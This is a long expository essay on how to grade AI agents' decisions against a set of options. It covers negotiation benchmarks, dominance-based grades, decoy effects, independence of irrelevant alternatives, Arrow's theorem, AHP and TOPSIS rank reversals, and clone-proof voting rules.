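Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, always with Gemini 3 Flash on the other side. The agents almost always completed the task, so a completion rate would have hidden how poorly they scored. They scored at or near 0 on purchases, where they gave away nearly all the available value, and below 0.5 on average for meetings. Telling them explicitly to pursue the user's interests helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its score by 0.21 on meetings and 0.12 on purchases.

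Because Microsoft built the tasks, it knows the best and worst outcomes exactly, so the agents cannot raise their grades by adding bad options to the list. The grade still depends on which outcomes are possible. Suppose three possible meeting times are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to the user. An agent that books the one worth 0.6 scores 0.25. If both people were also free at a time worth 0.1, the same booking would score 0.625. Microsoft counts scores of at least 0.5 as good outcomes, so the booking would count as good only if the fourth time were available.

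An agent can also score well by luck, for example by accepting a first offer that happens to be good. Microsoft therefore adds a second grade, due diligence, which measures how often the agent's actions match those of a fixed policy that gathers information, opens with a favorable offer and concedes slowly. On purchases, GPT-4.1 did badly on both grades in 95% of tasks. The other three models negotiated diligently but got poor deals in roughly 90% of theirs.

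Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, used the same formulas to train a model with 4 billion parameters on adapted versions of the two tasks. Failing to agree scores 0, the same as agreeing to the worst possible meeting time. After training on meetings, the model booked a meeting less often than a model without that training (74% of cases compared with 92%) but got the user's favorite time more often (38% compared with 16%). This is an improvement if a missed meeting is no worse than a badly timed one, but a user who urgently needs to meet might prefer the higher booking rate.

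For games with several issues to negotiate, Hua and colleagues also based the reward on what a fair and efficient deal would give the agent. The reward rises fastest around that deal. An outcome worth 60% of the maximum gets a reward of 0.64 if the fair deal is worth 50%, but only 0.35 if the fair deal is worth 80%. The same outcome's reward can therefore change when the fair deal changes, even if the best and worst outcomes stay the same.

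GPT-4.1 scored 0.804 on purchases in their version but close to 0 in Microsoft's. Both versions used the same formula, so the difference must come from the rest of the set-up, possibly including the opponents. Knowing the exact best and worst prices makes the grade precise, but a score against one seller is still weak evidence of how the agent would do against another.

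## Dominance-based grades, decoys and the size of the set

The percentile grade, regret and the min-max grade all need a single value for each option. In the supplier example, that value weights cost saving and reliability equally. If cost saving counted for less than about 46% of the total, rather than 50%, B would be worth more than A, and the agent's choice would be right instead of slightly mistaken.

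A grader who cannot justify a set of weights can use dominance instead. One supplier dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so it is the better choice whatever positive weights the company uses. Dominance depends only on how the options rank on each criterion, so the units don't matter.

### Two grades that need no weights

The dominance share is the fraction of the other options in the reference set that the chosen option dominates. A dominates C and E, and B dominates D and E, so both get 2/4, or 0.50. C and D each dominate only E and get 0.25, and E gets 0. *Multi-Dimensional Top-k Dominating Queries*, by Yiu and Mamoulis, uses the same count to rank entries in database searches, because the user doesn't have to supply a formula that combines attributes such as price and distance.

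An option's undominated grade is yes if no other option in the reference set dominates it, and no otherwise. A and B get a yes, and the other three suppliers get a no. Optimization researchers call the set of options with a yes the Pareto front.

A no is strong evidence of a mistake, since an agent that picked C when A was available gave up both money and reliability. A yes is much weaker evidence of a good choice. Suppose a sixth supplier scores 81 on cost saving and 0 on reliability. It saves the company the most money, so no other supplier dominates it and it gets the same yes as A and B. But its dominance share is 0, the lowest possible, because every other supplier is more reliable.

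### Choosing the winner with a decoy

A and B have equal dominance shares at first, but adding one supplier can break the tie. A decoy that scores 45 for cost saving and 70 for reliability adds one to B's count and nothing to A's, so B leads by three to two. Adding a supplier that scores 75 for cost saving and 45 for reliability instead gives A the same lead.

| Suppliers added | A's dominance share | B's dominance share |
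|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One at (45, 70) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| One at (75, 45) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Both of these | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Five at (0, 0) | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Whoever draws up the list can therefore decide whether A or B comes out ahead, just by including suppliers that the company has no reason to pick. Worthless suppliers don't have this effect, because A and B both dominate them, so they raise both shares equally.

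Decoys also influence people. In 1982, Huber and colleagues described the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy makes people favor the option that dominates it. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, show that a model of choice based on sums of ranks can produce the effect. A model in which options gain only by coming first on a criterion cannot, unless the criteria change too. Adding a decoy doesn't change the undominated grade either. A and B keep their yes in every row of the table, because only an option that dominates the chosen one can turn a yes into a no.

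A reference set can favor one option even if nobody has added a decoy. If rival suppliers' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100 on both criteria, A would dominate 40% of them and B 38%. If their scores for savings were instead spread evenly from 0 to 50, A would dominate 50% and B 76%. The dominance share needs no explicit weights, but the mix of rivals affects it much as weights would.

Yiu and Mamoulis give an example that compares 54 hotels on price and travel time to a conference. The second-ranked hotel dominates 50 others that lie close together on the chart, although the top hotel dominates it. Two hotels that no other hotel dominates rank below it. Yiu and Mamoulis defend this order by arguing that every guest who wants a cheap, nearby hotel would prefer the second-ranked one to those 50, so it is a safe recommendation once the top hotel is full. That is a good argument for a booking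 service, but it is less convincing for grading a decision, because a guest who booked the second hotel while the top one still had rooms made a clear mistake.

Their test on 19,112 season records of basketball players shows how easily the order can change. They compared the records on games played, points, rebounds and assists. Kevin Garnett's 2002 season dominated 18,062 others, and Julius Erving's 1974 season dominated 18,060. Erving played 84 games and Garnett 82, so adding three weak players who each played 83 games would have put Erving ahead.

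Some optimization methods count a high dominance share against an option. Zitzler and Thiele (1999), in *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, describe a program that repeatedly breeds new solutions from its current ones. It gives each undominated solution a "strength" proportional to the number of current solutions it dominates or equals. It prefers solutions with low strength because high strength suggests that many solutions already lie in that region, and the program is meant to find a wide range of trade-offs. The decoy that raises B's dominance share would make this program less likely to breed from B.

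### Longer lists

The number of rivals affects the two grades very differently. An option at the 80th percentile on each of two independent criteria beats a random rival on both with probability 0.8 × 0.8, so its expected dominance share is 0.64 whether there are ten rivals or a thousand. As with the percentile grade, adding rivals only makes the estimate more precise.

A random rival dominates this option with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. To get a yes, the option has to escape every one of them. If q is the chance that one rival dominates it, the chance of a yes against m independent rivals is

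(1 − q)^m

This is 0.66 with ten rivals but 0.02 with 100. In *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, Ilienko and Jin (2026) average the same expression over all possible options to study how many remain undominated.

The change is reasonable if the grader finds a real supplier that dominates the chosen one, because the agent did miss a better choice. But as with regret, two agents' results are comparable only if the grader searched equally hard for alternatives to both.

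A longer list also doesn't always make the undominated grade more informative. A random rival dominates an option at the 60th percentile on both criteria with probability 0.16. Both this option and the one at the 80th percentile will probably be undominated against two rivals, and almost certainly dominated when there are 100. Their chances of being undominated differ most with 11 rivals, when they are 0.15 for the option at the 60th percentile and 0.64 for the one at the 80th.

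One of the older methods that Zitzler and Thiele tested, by Horn and Nafpliotis, has an adjustable comparison set size. It picks two solutions and a random comparison set. If a member of the set dominates one of the two but no member dominates the other, the undominated solution wins. Otherwise, the method chooses the one in the less crowded region. Zitzler and Thiele tried comparison sets of 5% to 25% of the population and kept the size that worked best on each problem.

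### More criteria

Adding criteria makes dominance rarer. An option at the 80th percentile on each of d independent criteria has an expected dominance share of 0.8^d, which falls from 0.8 with one criterion to 0.33 with five, even though its percentile on each criterion stays the same. Its chance of being undominated rises, because a rival has to beat it on all five criteria to dominate it.

| Number of criteria | Expected dominance share of this option | Its chance of being undominated against 100 rivals | Expected number undominated among 100 random options |
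|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 44 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 94 |

The last column follows from an exact formula in Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*. Suppose the grader lines up n suppliers from the best on cost saving to the worst. Only the suppliers ahead of a given one can dominate it, so the supplier in position u is undominated if it is the most reliable of the first u. The chance of this is 1/u. The expected number of undominated suppliers is therefore

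1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

which grows like the natural logarithm of n. The same argument works for each further criterion. If U_d(n) is the expected number with d criteria, then U_1(n) = 1 and

U_d(n) = U_{d−1}(1)/1 + U_{d−1}(2)/2 + ... + U_{d−1}(n)/n

For a fixed number of criteria and a very long list, Ilienko and Jin give the approximation

U_d(n) ≈ (ln n)^(d−1) / (d − 1)!

This estimate shows how the number grows, but it is poor for short lists. With 100 options and five criteria it gives 19, while the exact figure is 44. With 10,000 options the exact figure is about 426, or 4% of the list. A yes on five criteria is therefore a much stronger distinction on a list of 10,000 than on a list of 100.

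Jacobovic and Zuk show when the grade stops distinguishing between options. If scores vary continuously and the criteria are independent, the chance that a random option out of n is undominated switches from near 0 to near 1 when the number of criteria passes about ln n, which is between four and five for 100 options. With ten criteria, even an option with the median score on every criterion has a 91% chance of being undominated against 100 rivals.

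Experiments agree well with this threshold. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) generated artificial problems with 1,024 possible solutions each. Fewer than 5% of the solutions were undominated with two criteria and more than 99% with 20. About half were undominated with seven criteria, which is close to the natural logarithm of 1,024 (6.9).

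Real criteria are rarely independent. Allmendinger and colleagues note that positive correlation makes dominance more common and negative correlation makes it rarer. If reliable suppliers also tend to be cheap, a few will dominate most of the rest. But if reliable suppliers charge more, as they often do, most suppliers may be undominated even with two criteria.

Coarse scores also affect how many options are undominated. If each supplier either passes or fails on cost and on reliability, with even odds, a quarter of them will pass both tests on average. Nothing can dominate those suppliers, so about a quarter of even a very long list stays undominated.

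With enough criteria, the dominance share stops being useful too. One option dominates another on all of d independent criteria with probability 1/2^d, so the chance of any dominance among n options is at most n(n − 1)/2^d. For 100 options and 20 criteria this is below 1%, so every option would almost always get a dominance share of 0 and a yes on the undominated grade. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) makes a similar point about search programs, some of which end up choosing at random from the undominated solutions.

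Researchers have proposed many looser versions of dominance to deal with this, and *Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Based on Adversarial Decomposition* (2017) lists several. One, ε-dominance, lets an option dominate another despite falling short by up to a small tolerance. With a tolerance of ten points, A also beats D and B also beats C, so their shares both rise from 0.50 to 0.75. Yiu and Mamoulis instead count the combinations of criteria on which one option dominates another. Two criteria give three combinations, each criterion alone and both together. A and B then tie at eight points each.

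Both versions make more options comparable, but neither prevents the decoy from affecting the grades. Adding the supplier at (45, 70) puts B ahead by 4 to 3 with the tolerance and by 11 to 9 on the count of combinations.

### Which pairs keep their order

Dominance is transitive, so if x dominates y, it also dominates everything that y dominates. Since x dominates y as well, its dominance share is higher than y's by at least 1/(n − 1) in any reference set of n options that contains both. For example, A dominates C, so no added supplier can raise C's share to A's level. Yiu and Mamoulis point out that the option with the highest dominance share is therefore always undominated.

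Other pairs have no such protection. Suppose x and y have different scores and neither dominates the other. Then x is better than y on at least one criterion, and x dominates any slightly worse copy of itself that keeps most of this advantage, while y does not. If y leads by L options, adding L + 1 such copies puts x ahead. This works for any such pair, including A and B, as long as the scales are fine enough to allow slightly worse copies.

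The guarantee covers fewer pairs as the number of criteria grows. Allmendinger and colleagues calculate that one of two random options dominates the other with probability 1/2^(d−1) if the d criteria are independent. That is half of all pairs with two criteria, one in 16 with five and one in 512 with ten.

A grader can protect the remaining pairs by comparing every option with the same fixed set. Figueira, Greco and Roy (2019) do this in *ELECTRE-Score* for outranking methods, which compare options in pairs by weighing the criteria for and against each one. They acknowledge that these methods' results can depend on irrelevant alternatives. In their version, the analyst chooses several sets of reference options in advance and gives each set a score. The method compares each new option with these sets and gives it a range of scores, so adding another supplier to the list doesn't change the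 ranges for A and B. But the analyst's choice of reference options can still favor A or B, as a decoy can.

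## Why combining several criteria can reverse the order of two options

Neither A nor B dominates the other, so a grader who wants to rank them has to combine cost saving and reliability. Averaging the two scores puts A ahead by 65 to 63, whatever other suppliers are on the list. With many other methods, adding or removing a supplier that nobody should pick can change whether A or B comes first.

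### Three versions of independence

So far, IIA has meant that the comparison of two options must not depend on which other options are present. Economists and psychologists use the name for several related requirements, and a grading rule can meet one but not another.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's version of the requirement comes from voting theory. Under it, a group's ranking of two options must depend only on how each member ranks those two. Even if the set of options stays the same, the order of two candidates must not change when some voters change their minds only about a third. When options are added or removed, Arrow's version amounts to the requirement used so far.

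The choice version concerns only the winner. Someone who picks an option from a list must still pick it after other options are removed. In a well-known joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser violates this requirement when he orders apple pie rather than blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. A rule that swaps only the options in fourth and fifth place violates Arrow's version but not this one.

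The psychologist Duncan Luce's version applies to probabilities and other shares. If people choose A twice as often as B when only those two are available, they must still choose A twice as often as B when C is added, although both shares may fall. This version is the strictest of the three, because a rule that preserves the ratios between options also preserves their order.

Percentile grades based on a single value satisfy the first two versions but not Luce's, because A's grade was 1.33 times B's on the list of five suppliers and 1.125 times B's on the list of ten. This is the same level shift as before, and it matters only to someone who uses the ratio of the grades.

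### Criteria as voters

Each criterion ranks the suppliers, much as a voter ranks candidates. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives an option one point for every other option it beats in each ranking and adds up the points. Dividing the total by the number of criteria and by n − 1, where n is the number of options, gives the option's average percentile grade. A grader who averages percentile grades is therefore using a Borda count. Gordienko and colleagues also used one when they averaged language models' ranks on accuracy, speed and brevity.

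A beats four suppliers on cost saving and two on reliability. B beats two on cost saving and four on reliability, so they tie at six points. Adding a few suppliers puts first B and then A ahead:

| Suppliers added | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| One at (45, 70) | 5 + 2 = 7 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Also (75, 45) and (74, 44) | 7 + 4 = 11 | 3 + 7 = 10 |

B dominates the first of the new suppliers and A dominates the other two, so the company has no reason to pick any of them.

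A new supplier that loses to both A and B on a criterion gives each of them a point, and one that beats both gives them nothing. Only a supplier that falls between them on some criterion can change the gap in their points. The one at (45, 70) falls between A's 50 and B's 76 on reliability, so B gets a point there and A doesn't. The other two fall between B's 50 and A's 80 on cost saving, so A gets a point from each there and B doesn't. The Borda count measures the distance between A and B by the number of suppliers between them, which is a poor measure of how much better one of them is.

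The Borda count also violates Arrow's version of the independence condition, even when no supplier enters or leaves. Suppose the grader finds an error in D's offer and raises its cost saving from 30 to 55. D now ranks above B on cost saving but still below A. B therefore loses a point, and A leads B by six points to five, although neither A's offer nor B's has changed.

People's choices show the same kind of reversal. Basu Mallik and colleagues model a buyer who gives each criterion some amount of attention. The buyer's chance of choosing an option depends on its rank on each criterion, counted from the bottom and multiplied by the attention that criterion gets. If cost saving gets 0.6 and reliability gets 0.9, a buyer offered only A and B chooses A 35% of the time, B 40% and neither 25%. With the supplier at (75, 45) added, the buyer chooses A 30% of the time and B 27.5%. Adding this supplier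 reverses the order whenever cost saving gets less attention than reliability but more than half as much.

The same model cannot reproduce the compromise effect, people's tendency to favor a middle option between two extremes. With three options and two criteria, each extreme ranks first on one criterion and last on the other, while the middle option ranks second on both. Because the model adds up ranks, the middle option's chance of being chosen is always exactly halfway between those of the extremes, so it can't be the highest. Basu Mallik and colleagues note that the effect would require a curved scale, on which moving from last to second is worth more than moving from second to first.

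Graders who add up ranks have the same limitation. Suppose they compare A and B with a supplier at (79, 75), which is nearly as cheap as A and nearly as reliable as B. Its value is 77, far above the other two, but adding up ranks gives all three suppliers two points.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can avoid this kind of problem without giving up something else. Applied to grading, his theorem means that no rule can meet all four of the following conditions when it combines rankings of three or more options on two or more criteria into one overall ranking. The rule must work whatever the separate rankings are, put one option above another if every criterion does, meet Arrow's version of IIA, and not let a single criterion decide every comparison.

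The Borda count violates IIA. Ranking the suppliers by cost saving alone would satisfy IIA but ignore reliability. A grader could instead compare each pair of suppliers separately and count the criteria that each one wins. Other suppliers then can't affect the comparison of A and B, but the results don't form a ranking. A ties with B and B ties with C, at one criterion each, yet A beats C on both. With three criteria, the comparisons can go in a circle, where each of three suppliers beats the next on two criteria. Dominance avoids the theorem because it leaves some pairs unranked.

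The theorem does not apply to numerical scores that are comparable across criteria. In the supplier example, a point of cost saving counts as much as a point of reliability. Each supplier's average depends only on its own two scores, so adding a third supplier cannot change the order of A and B. The difficulty is justifying the equal weighting, since B overtakes A if cost saving counts for less than about 46% of the total.

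The scale for each criterion also has to stay fixed. Graders often rescale each criterion with min-max grades and then average the results. With the original five suppliers, A gets 0.72 and B gets 0.75. Adding a sixth supplier that scores zero on both criteria raises A to 0.83 and B to 0.81, which reverses their order.

The rescaling changed the weights. Cost saving originally ranged from 20 to 80 and reliability from 30 to 76, so rescaling made one original point of reliability count for more than one of cost saving. In terms of the original points, cost saving had a weight of 43%. Adding the worthless supplier makes both ranges start at zero, which raises the weight of cost saving to 49%. A and B change places at 46%, so adding a worthless supplier can reverse their order when the grader rescales each criterion before combining them.

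### The dispute over the Analytic Hierarchy Process

The best-known argument about such reversals concerns the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) describes AHP as one of the most widely used methods of its kind, with applications from agriculture to space engineering.

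A decision maker using AHP compares the options in pairs on each criterion and says how many times better one is than the other. The method turns these ratios into scores and, in its original form, divides them by their total so they add up to 1 on each criterion. It then multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up each option's results.

In 1983, Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that adding an exact copy of the best option can move it out of first place. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) retell the example. On three equally important criteria, option X scores 1, 9 and 8, option Y scores 9, 1 and 9, and option Z scores 1 on each. When each score is divided by the total for its criterion and the results are averaged, Y leads X by 0.470 to 0.451. After a copy of Y is added, the same calculation puts X ahead of Y by 0.365 to 0.289.

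The reversal can happen even when the new option isn't a copy of an existing one. *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) gives a smaller example with two equally important criteria. Y is three times as good as X on the first criterion, and X is three times as good as Y on the second, so they tie. The new option Z is two thirds as good as Y on the first criterion and equal to Y on the second, so Y dominates Z.

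| Option | First criterion | Second criterion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, without Z | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Y, without Z | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| X, with Z | 1/6 | 3/5 | 23/60 |
| Y, with Z | 3/6 | 1/5 | 21/60 |
| Z | 2/6 | 1/5 | 16/60 |

Z gets a third of the points on the first criterion, where Y is strong, but only a fifth on the second, where X is strong. Adding Z as a decoy therefore hurts Y, even though Y dominates Z. Under the Borda count, with half a point for a tie, adding Z would have put Y ahead of X by 2.5 to 2.

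Schoner traces the reversal to the criterion weights. Adding Z raises the total on the first criterion from four units to six and on the second from four to five. Because the weights stay at one half each, a unit on the first criterion loses more of its worth than a unit on the second. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, give the same explanation and suggest adjusting the weights in proportion to the new totals. In Schoner's example, the weights become 6/11 and 5/11, and X and Y still tie at 4/11 each.

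This remedy depends on an unusual idea of what a weight means. In Schoner's example, one house's location is worth 20 and its size 5, while another's location is worth 4 and its size 10. Location matters four times as much as size for the first house, but size matters 2.5 times as much as location for the second. A buyer therefore can't say whether location or size is more important without knowing which houses the question refers to. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, calls AHP's rankings arbitrary when the criterion weights are set independently of the options.

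Reversals also occur in practice. *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Holder, 1990) reexamines a study that used AHP to help British Airways choose a computer operating system. Of three candidates, DB2 had come out slightly ahead of TPF, with ACP last. To avoid reversals, the study had used a remedy from Belton and Gear, which sets the best score on each criterion to 1 instead of making the scores add up to 1. Removing ACP still put TPF ahead of DB2, by 0.68 to 0.62, because ACP had the best score on some criteria and removing it changed the scale for those. Holder didn't have the original pairwise judgments and had to assume that they were consistent.

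*The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified* (Kazibudzki, 2022) lists several other versions of AHP proposed as remedies and the counterexamples that followed them. Kazibudzki thinks that the judgments behind AHP scores are imprecise, and that examples treating the scores as exact therefore don't prove that reversals occur. Imprecision is a good reason to distrust a lead of 0.470 to 0.451, but it can't explain Schoner's reversal, in which every judgment is exact and consistent.

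### Saaty's defense

Saaty didn't regard all reversals as errors. In *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, he distinguishes rating options one at a time against a standard from comparing them with each other. Rating treats the options as independent, so adding one should never change the order of the others. The order may change when options are compared, because each score then depends on the number and quality of the other options. In his view, the decision maker has to judge which approach suits the problem.

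Saaty also shows how to prevent a reversal while still using comparisons. In one example with two equally important criteria, X is three times as good as Y on efficiency, and Y is twice as good as X on cost. Setting the best score on each criterion to 1 gives X an overall score of 0.75 and Y 0.67. A new option, Z, is twice as good as X on efficiency but only an eighth as good as Y on cost. If the decision maker resets the best score on each criterion to 1, Y gets 0.58, Z gets 0.56 and X gets 0.50, so Y overtakes X. Saaty's solution is to keep the original best options as the standard and let new options score above 1. X and Y then keep their scores, and Z gets 1.06.

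Freezing the standard prevents the reversal, but the final order then depends on when each option was added. If Z is on the list from the start, Y ranks first and X last. If Z is added later, Z ranks first and Y last, even though the options and judgments are the same. A frozen standard is therefore stable only after someone has chosen it, and that choice needs a better justification than which options were listed first.

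Peng and colleagues find a similar effect in a later version of Belton and Gear's method. The method ranks Y above X when they start with one option and add the others, but X above Y when they start with a different option. They treat this as proof that the method fails. But they give the criteria equal weights at the start of both runs, when only one option is present, so the weights refer to a different option in each run. By Schoner's reasoning, the two runs describe decision makers with different preferences, who could reasonably rank X and Y differently.

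### Distances from an ideal option

TOPSIS, another widely used method, grades each option by its distance from two imaginary ones. The ideal option combines the best score on each criterion, and the anti-ideal combines the worst. If d⁺ is an option's distance from the ideal and d⁻ its distance from the anti-ideal, its grade is

closeness = d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻)

The grade is 1 for an option that matches the ideal and 0 for one that matches the anti-ideal. Before measuring the distances, the grader has to put the criteria on a common scale, for example by dividing each score by the best on that criterion. A new option can therefore change the scale as well as the ideal and the anti-ideal.

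Shih, Shyur and Hu (2026), in *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS*, analyze when this causes a reversal. Their example compares four fighter aircraft on three equally weighted criteria. The third aircraft scores 1.8, 2,000 and 21,000, and the fourth scores 2.2, 1,800 and 20,000. The third is barely ahead, with a closeness grade of 0.380 to the fourth's 0.378. Adding a fifth aircraft that matches the best existing score on the second criterion, 2,700, doesn't change their order. But if its score on that criterion is more than about 20% above 2,700, the fourth aircraft overtakes the third. At 3,375, for instance, the third's grade is 0.294 and the fourth's is 0.299.

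A strong newcomer causes this reversal, rather than a decoy. The third aircraft leads partly because of its score on the second criterion, and when the newcomer raises the best score on that criterion, the difference between 2,000 and 1,800 shrinks on the common scale. Shih and colleagues find that when a newcomer raises the best score on one criterion, two options can switch order only if the leading one is stronger on that criterion. The two options also have to be nearly tied, so a grader can check for close pairs before trusting a TOPSIS ranking.

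To rule out reversals, Shih and colleagues recommend fixing the ideal and anti-ideal at values that don't depend on the list, as the related method SPOTIS does. But the resulting order can differ from the original one. With the anti-ideal at zero on every criterion and the ideal at the best scores of the original four aircraft, the fourth aircraft scores higher than the third, 0.803 to 0.790, even before any aircraft are added. Adding aircraft can't then change this order, but that doesn't show that the fourth aircraft is better.

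### When the menu should matter

A new option can rationally change how someone ranks the old ones by providing evidence about them. Luce and Howard Raiffa gave a famous example in 1957. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant prefers salmon if the cook is good but orders steak, which a bad cook is less likely to ruin. The diner then learns that the restaurant also serves frogs' legs and, despite not wanting them, concludes that the cook must be good and switches to salmon.

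Schoner accepts the diner's reversal and proposes a test to distinguish it from reversals in AHP. A justified reversal should survive the removal of the option that caused it. If the waiter returns to say that the frogs' legs have just run out, the diner will still want salmon, because the evidence about the chef remains. In AHP, removing the option restores the old order, which suggests that the decision maker learned nothing from it.

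The economist Amartya Sen gave examples that complicate Schoner's test. In one, a polite guest won't take the last apple from a basket but will take one if there are two. Removing the second apple changes the guest's choice, which fails the test but is sensible, because taking the only apple would be impolite. In another example, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines when offered a choice of tea or cocaine. This resembles the diner's case, because the second offer reveals something about the host.

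One reply is that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, so the guest's preferences never reversed. That is reasonable here, but if theorists can redescribe options freely, they can explain away any reversal, and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) no longer rules anything out. A redescription should therefore identify a difference that the decision maker has reason to care about.

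Saaty uses similar cases to defend AHP in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*. A shopper is about to buy one of two hats, finds that the shop has a second copy of it, and buys the other to avoid meeting someone in the same hat. In Saaty's calculation, the preferred hat first leads by 0.6 to 0.4, then trails by about 0.24 to 0.51. But Saaty also changes the shopper's judgment of the hats' rarity, from equally rare to six to one in favor of the other hat. If that judgment had stayed equal, the preferred hat would still lead by 0.37 to 0.26. The reversal comes from the new judgment about rarity, which a method with fixed scales could also represent.

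Saaty also retells a case in which a company values Jack above Susan because Jack has scarce computer skills. It then hires John, who has similar skills, and Susan becomes more valuable than Jack. This reversal is also sensible, but it happens because John now works there. If the company had rejected John, it would have depended on Jack as much as before. Similarly, signing a contract with one reliable supplier may make another less useful, but merely including the first in a comparison does not.

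An agent whose choices look inconsistent may have a good reason for them. It might pick B from a short list and A from a longer one because the extra offers show that replacements are easy to find, which makes B's reliability less important. A grader who marks this as a mistake merely because it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) ignores information that the agent used.

The frogs' legs example does much less to excuse a reversal by a grading formula. The diner heard about the frogs' legs before ordering, but the agent's choice could not have drawn on suppliers that the grader added afterwards. Even when an added option carries information, the formulas don't use it. When Schoner's decoy is added, the Borda count and AHP move X and Y in opposite directions, though the evidence is the same for both. A grader who learns something from a new offer should revise the scores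 or weights and give the reason.

Saaty accepts that fairness can require a fixed order when there are many options and the evaluator doesn't control which ones arrive, as in university admissions or military promotions. Schoner uses admissions to make the same point against AHP. Tomorrow's applications can change today's ranking if a committee compares applicants with each other, but not if it rates them against fixed standards. Grading AI agents while new agents and options keep arriving is more like admissions than like buying a hat, so even Saaty's defense supports fixed standards there.

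## Near-duplicate options and ways to discount them

If supplier A appears on the list under two names, the company has no new choice, but the grader counts two suppliers better than B, so B's percentile grade falls from 3/4 to 3/5. With four extra names for A, it falls to 3/8. Four extra names for E, the worst supplier, would raise it from 3/4 to 7/8. Under the update rule for percentiles, each copy raises B's grade if B beats the original and lowers it if B doesn't.

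Exact copies don't affect regret or the min-max grade, because they don't change the best or worst value. They affect the standard score, because they pull the mean towards their own value. Four copies of B would lower its standard score from 0.93 to 0.59.

### Ties and shared credit

Copies of the chosen option tie with it, so the grader needs a rule for ties. With four exact copies of B on the list, B beats three of the eight other options, ties with its four copies and loses to A.

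| Treatment of ties | B's grade with four copies | B's grade as copies multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Count as losses | 3/8 | approaches 0 |
| Count as half a win | 5/8 | approaches 1/2 |
| Count as wins | 7/8 | approaches 1 |
| Leave out | 3/4 | stays at 3/4 |

Researchers count ties differently. QRPO, the training method based on quantile rewards, counts them as wins, while *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) counts each as half a win. Leaving ties out is the only treatment that keeps B at 0.75, but it works only for exact ties. If the grader estimates each copy's value separately, small random errors will put the five identical suppliers in an arbitrary order, and B is equally likely to get 3/8, 4/8, 5/8, 6/8 or 7/8.

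Copies can also hurt the option they duplicate. In *Potential Outcome Rankings for Counterfactual Decision Making*, Kawakami and Tian (2026) study grading an action by the probability that it would give an individual the best outcome. In their example, eight students could each take one of three classes. The class with the highest average score, 50, is best for only one student. A class averaging 49.4 is best for four students, and one averaging 43.8 is best for three.

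Kawakami and Tian do not consider ties, but near-duplicates make them hard to avoid. If the school splits the class that is best for four students into two identical sections that share the credit, each section gets 25%. The class with the lowest average now leads with 37.5%, although no student would do better or worse than before. Adding the two sections' probabilities restores the 50%, if the grader knows they are the same class.

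### Voting rules that withstand clones

Elections have the same problem when similar candidates split the vote. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The two Republicans together received about 60% of the vote, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923.

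In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition to rule this out. Candidates form a set of clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether a member of the set wins, or whether any particular candidate outside it wins.

The Borda count fails this condition. If we treat each criterion as a voter, the decoy that scores 45 on cost saving and 70 on reliability is a clone of B, because no other supplier comes between them on either criterion. Adding the decoy broke the tie between A and B in B's favor. Tideman's clones need not be very similar, since this decoy is five points worse than B on one criterion and six on the other. Conversely, two almost identical suppliers would not be clones if a third fell between them on either criterion.

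Plurality voting, which counts only first places, also fails. Single transferable vote passes. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. The Schulze method and Split Cycle also pass. Both compare candidates in pairs and resolve any circular results. Ranked Pairs accepts majority results from largest to smallest, skipping any that would create a circle. Its original version fails because of how it handles ties, but the method passes if one fixed voter's ranking breaks them.

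Independence of clones protects the group without ensuring that its best member wins. In an election adapted from Berker and colleagues, Ann and Amy are clones:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ann | Amy | Bob | Carl |
| 2 | Amy | Ann | Bob | Carl |
| 4 | Bob | Carl | Amy | Ann |
| 3 | Carl | Amy | Ann | Bob |

In an election with 12 voters and four candidates, Ann, Amy, Bob and Carl, Bob wins under plurality voting with four first places. Ann would have won with five if Amy had not run. Under single transferable vote, Amy drops out first and her two votes go to Ann. Carl drops out next, and Ann beats Bob by eight to four. Single transferable vote therefore elects Ann with or without Amy in the race, as independence of clones requires, even though nine of the 12 voters prefer Amy to Ann.

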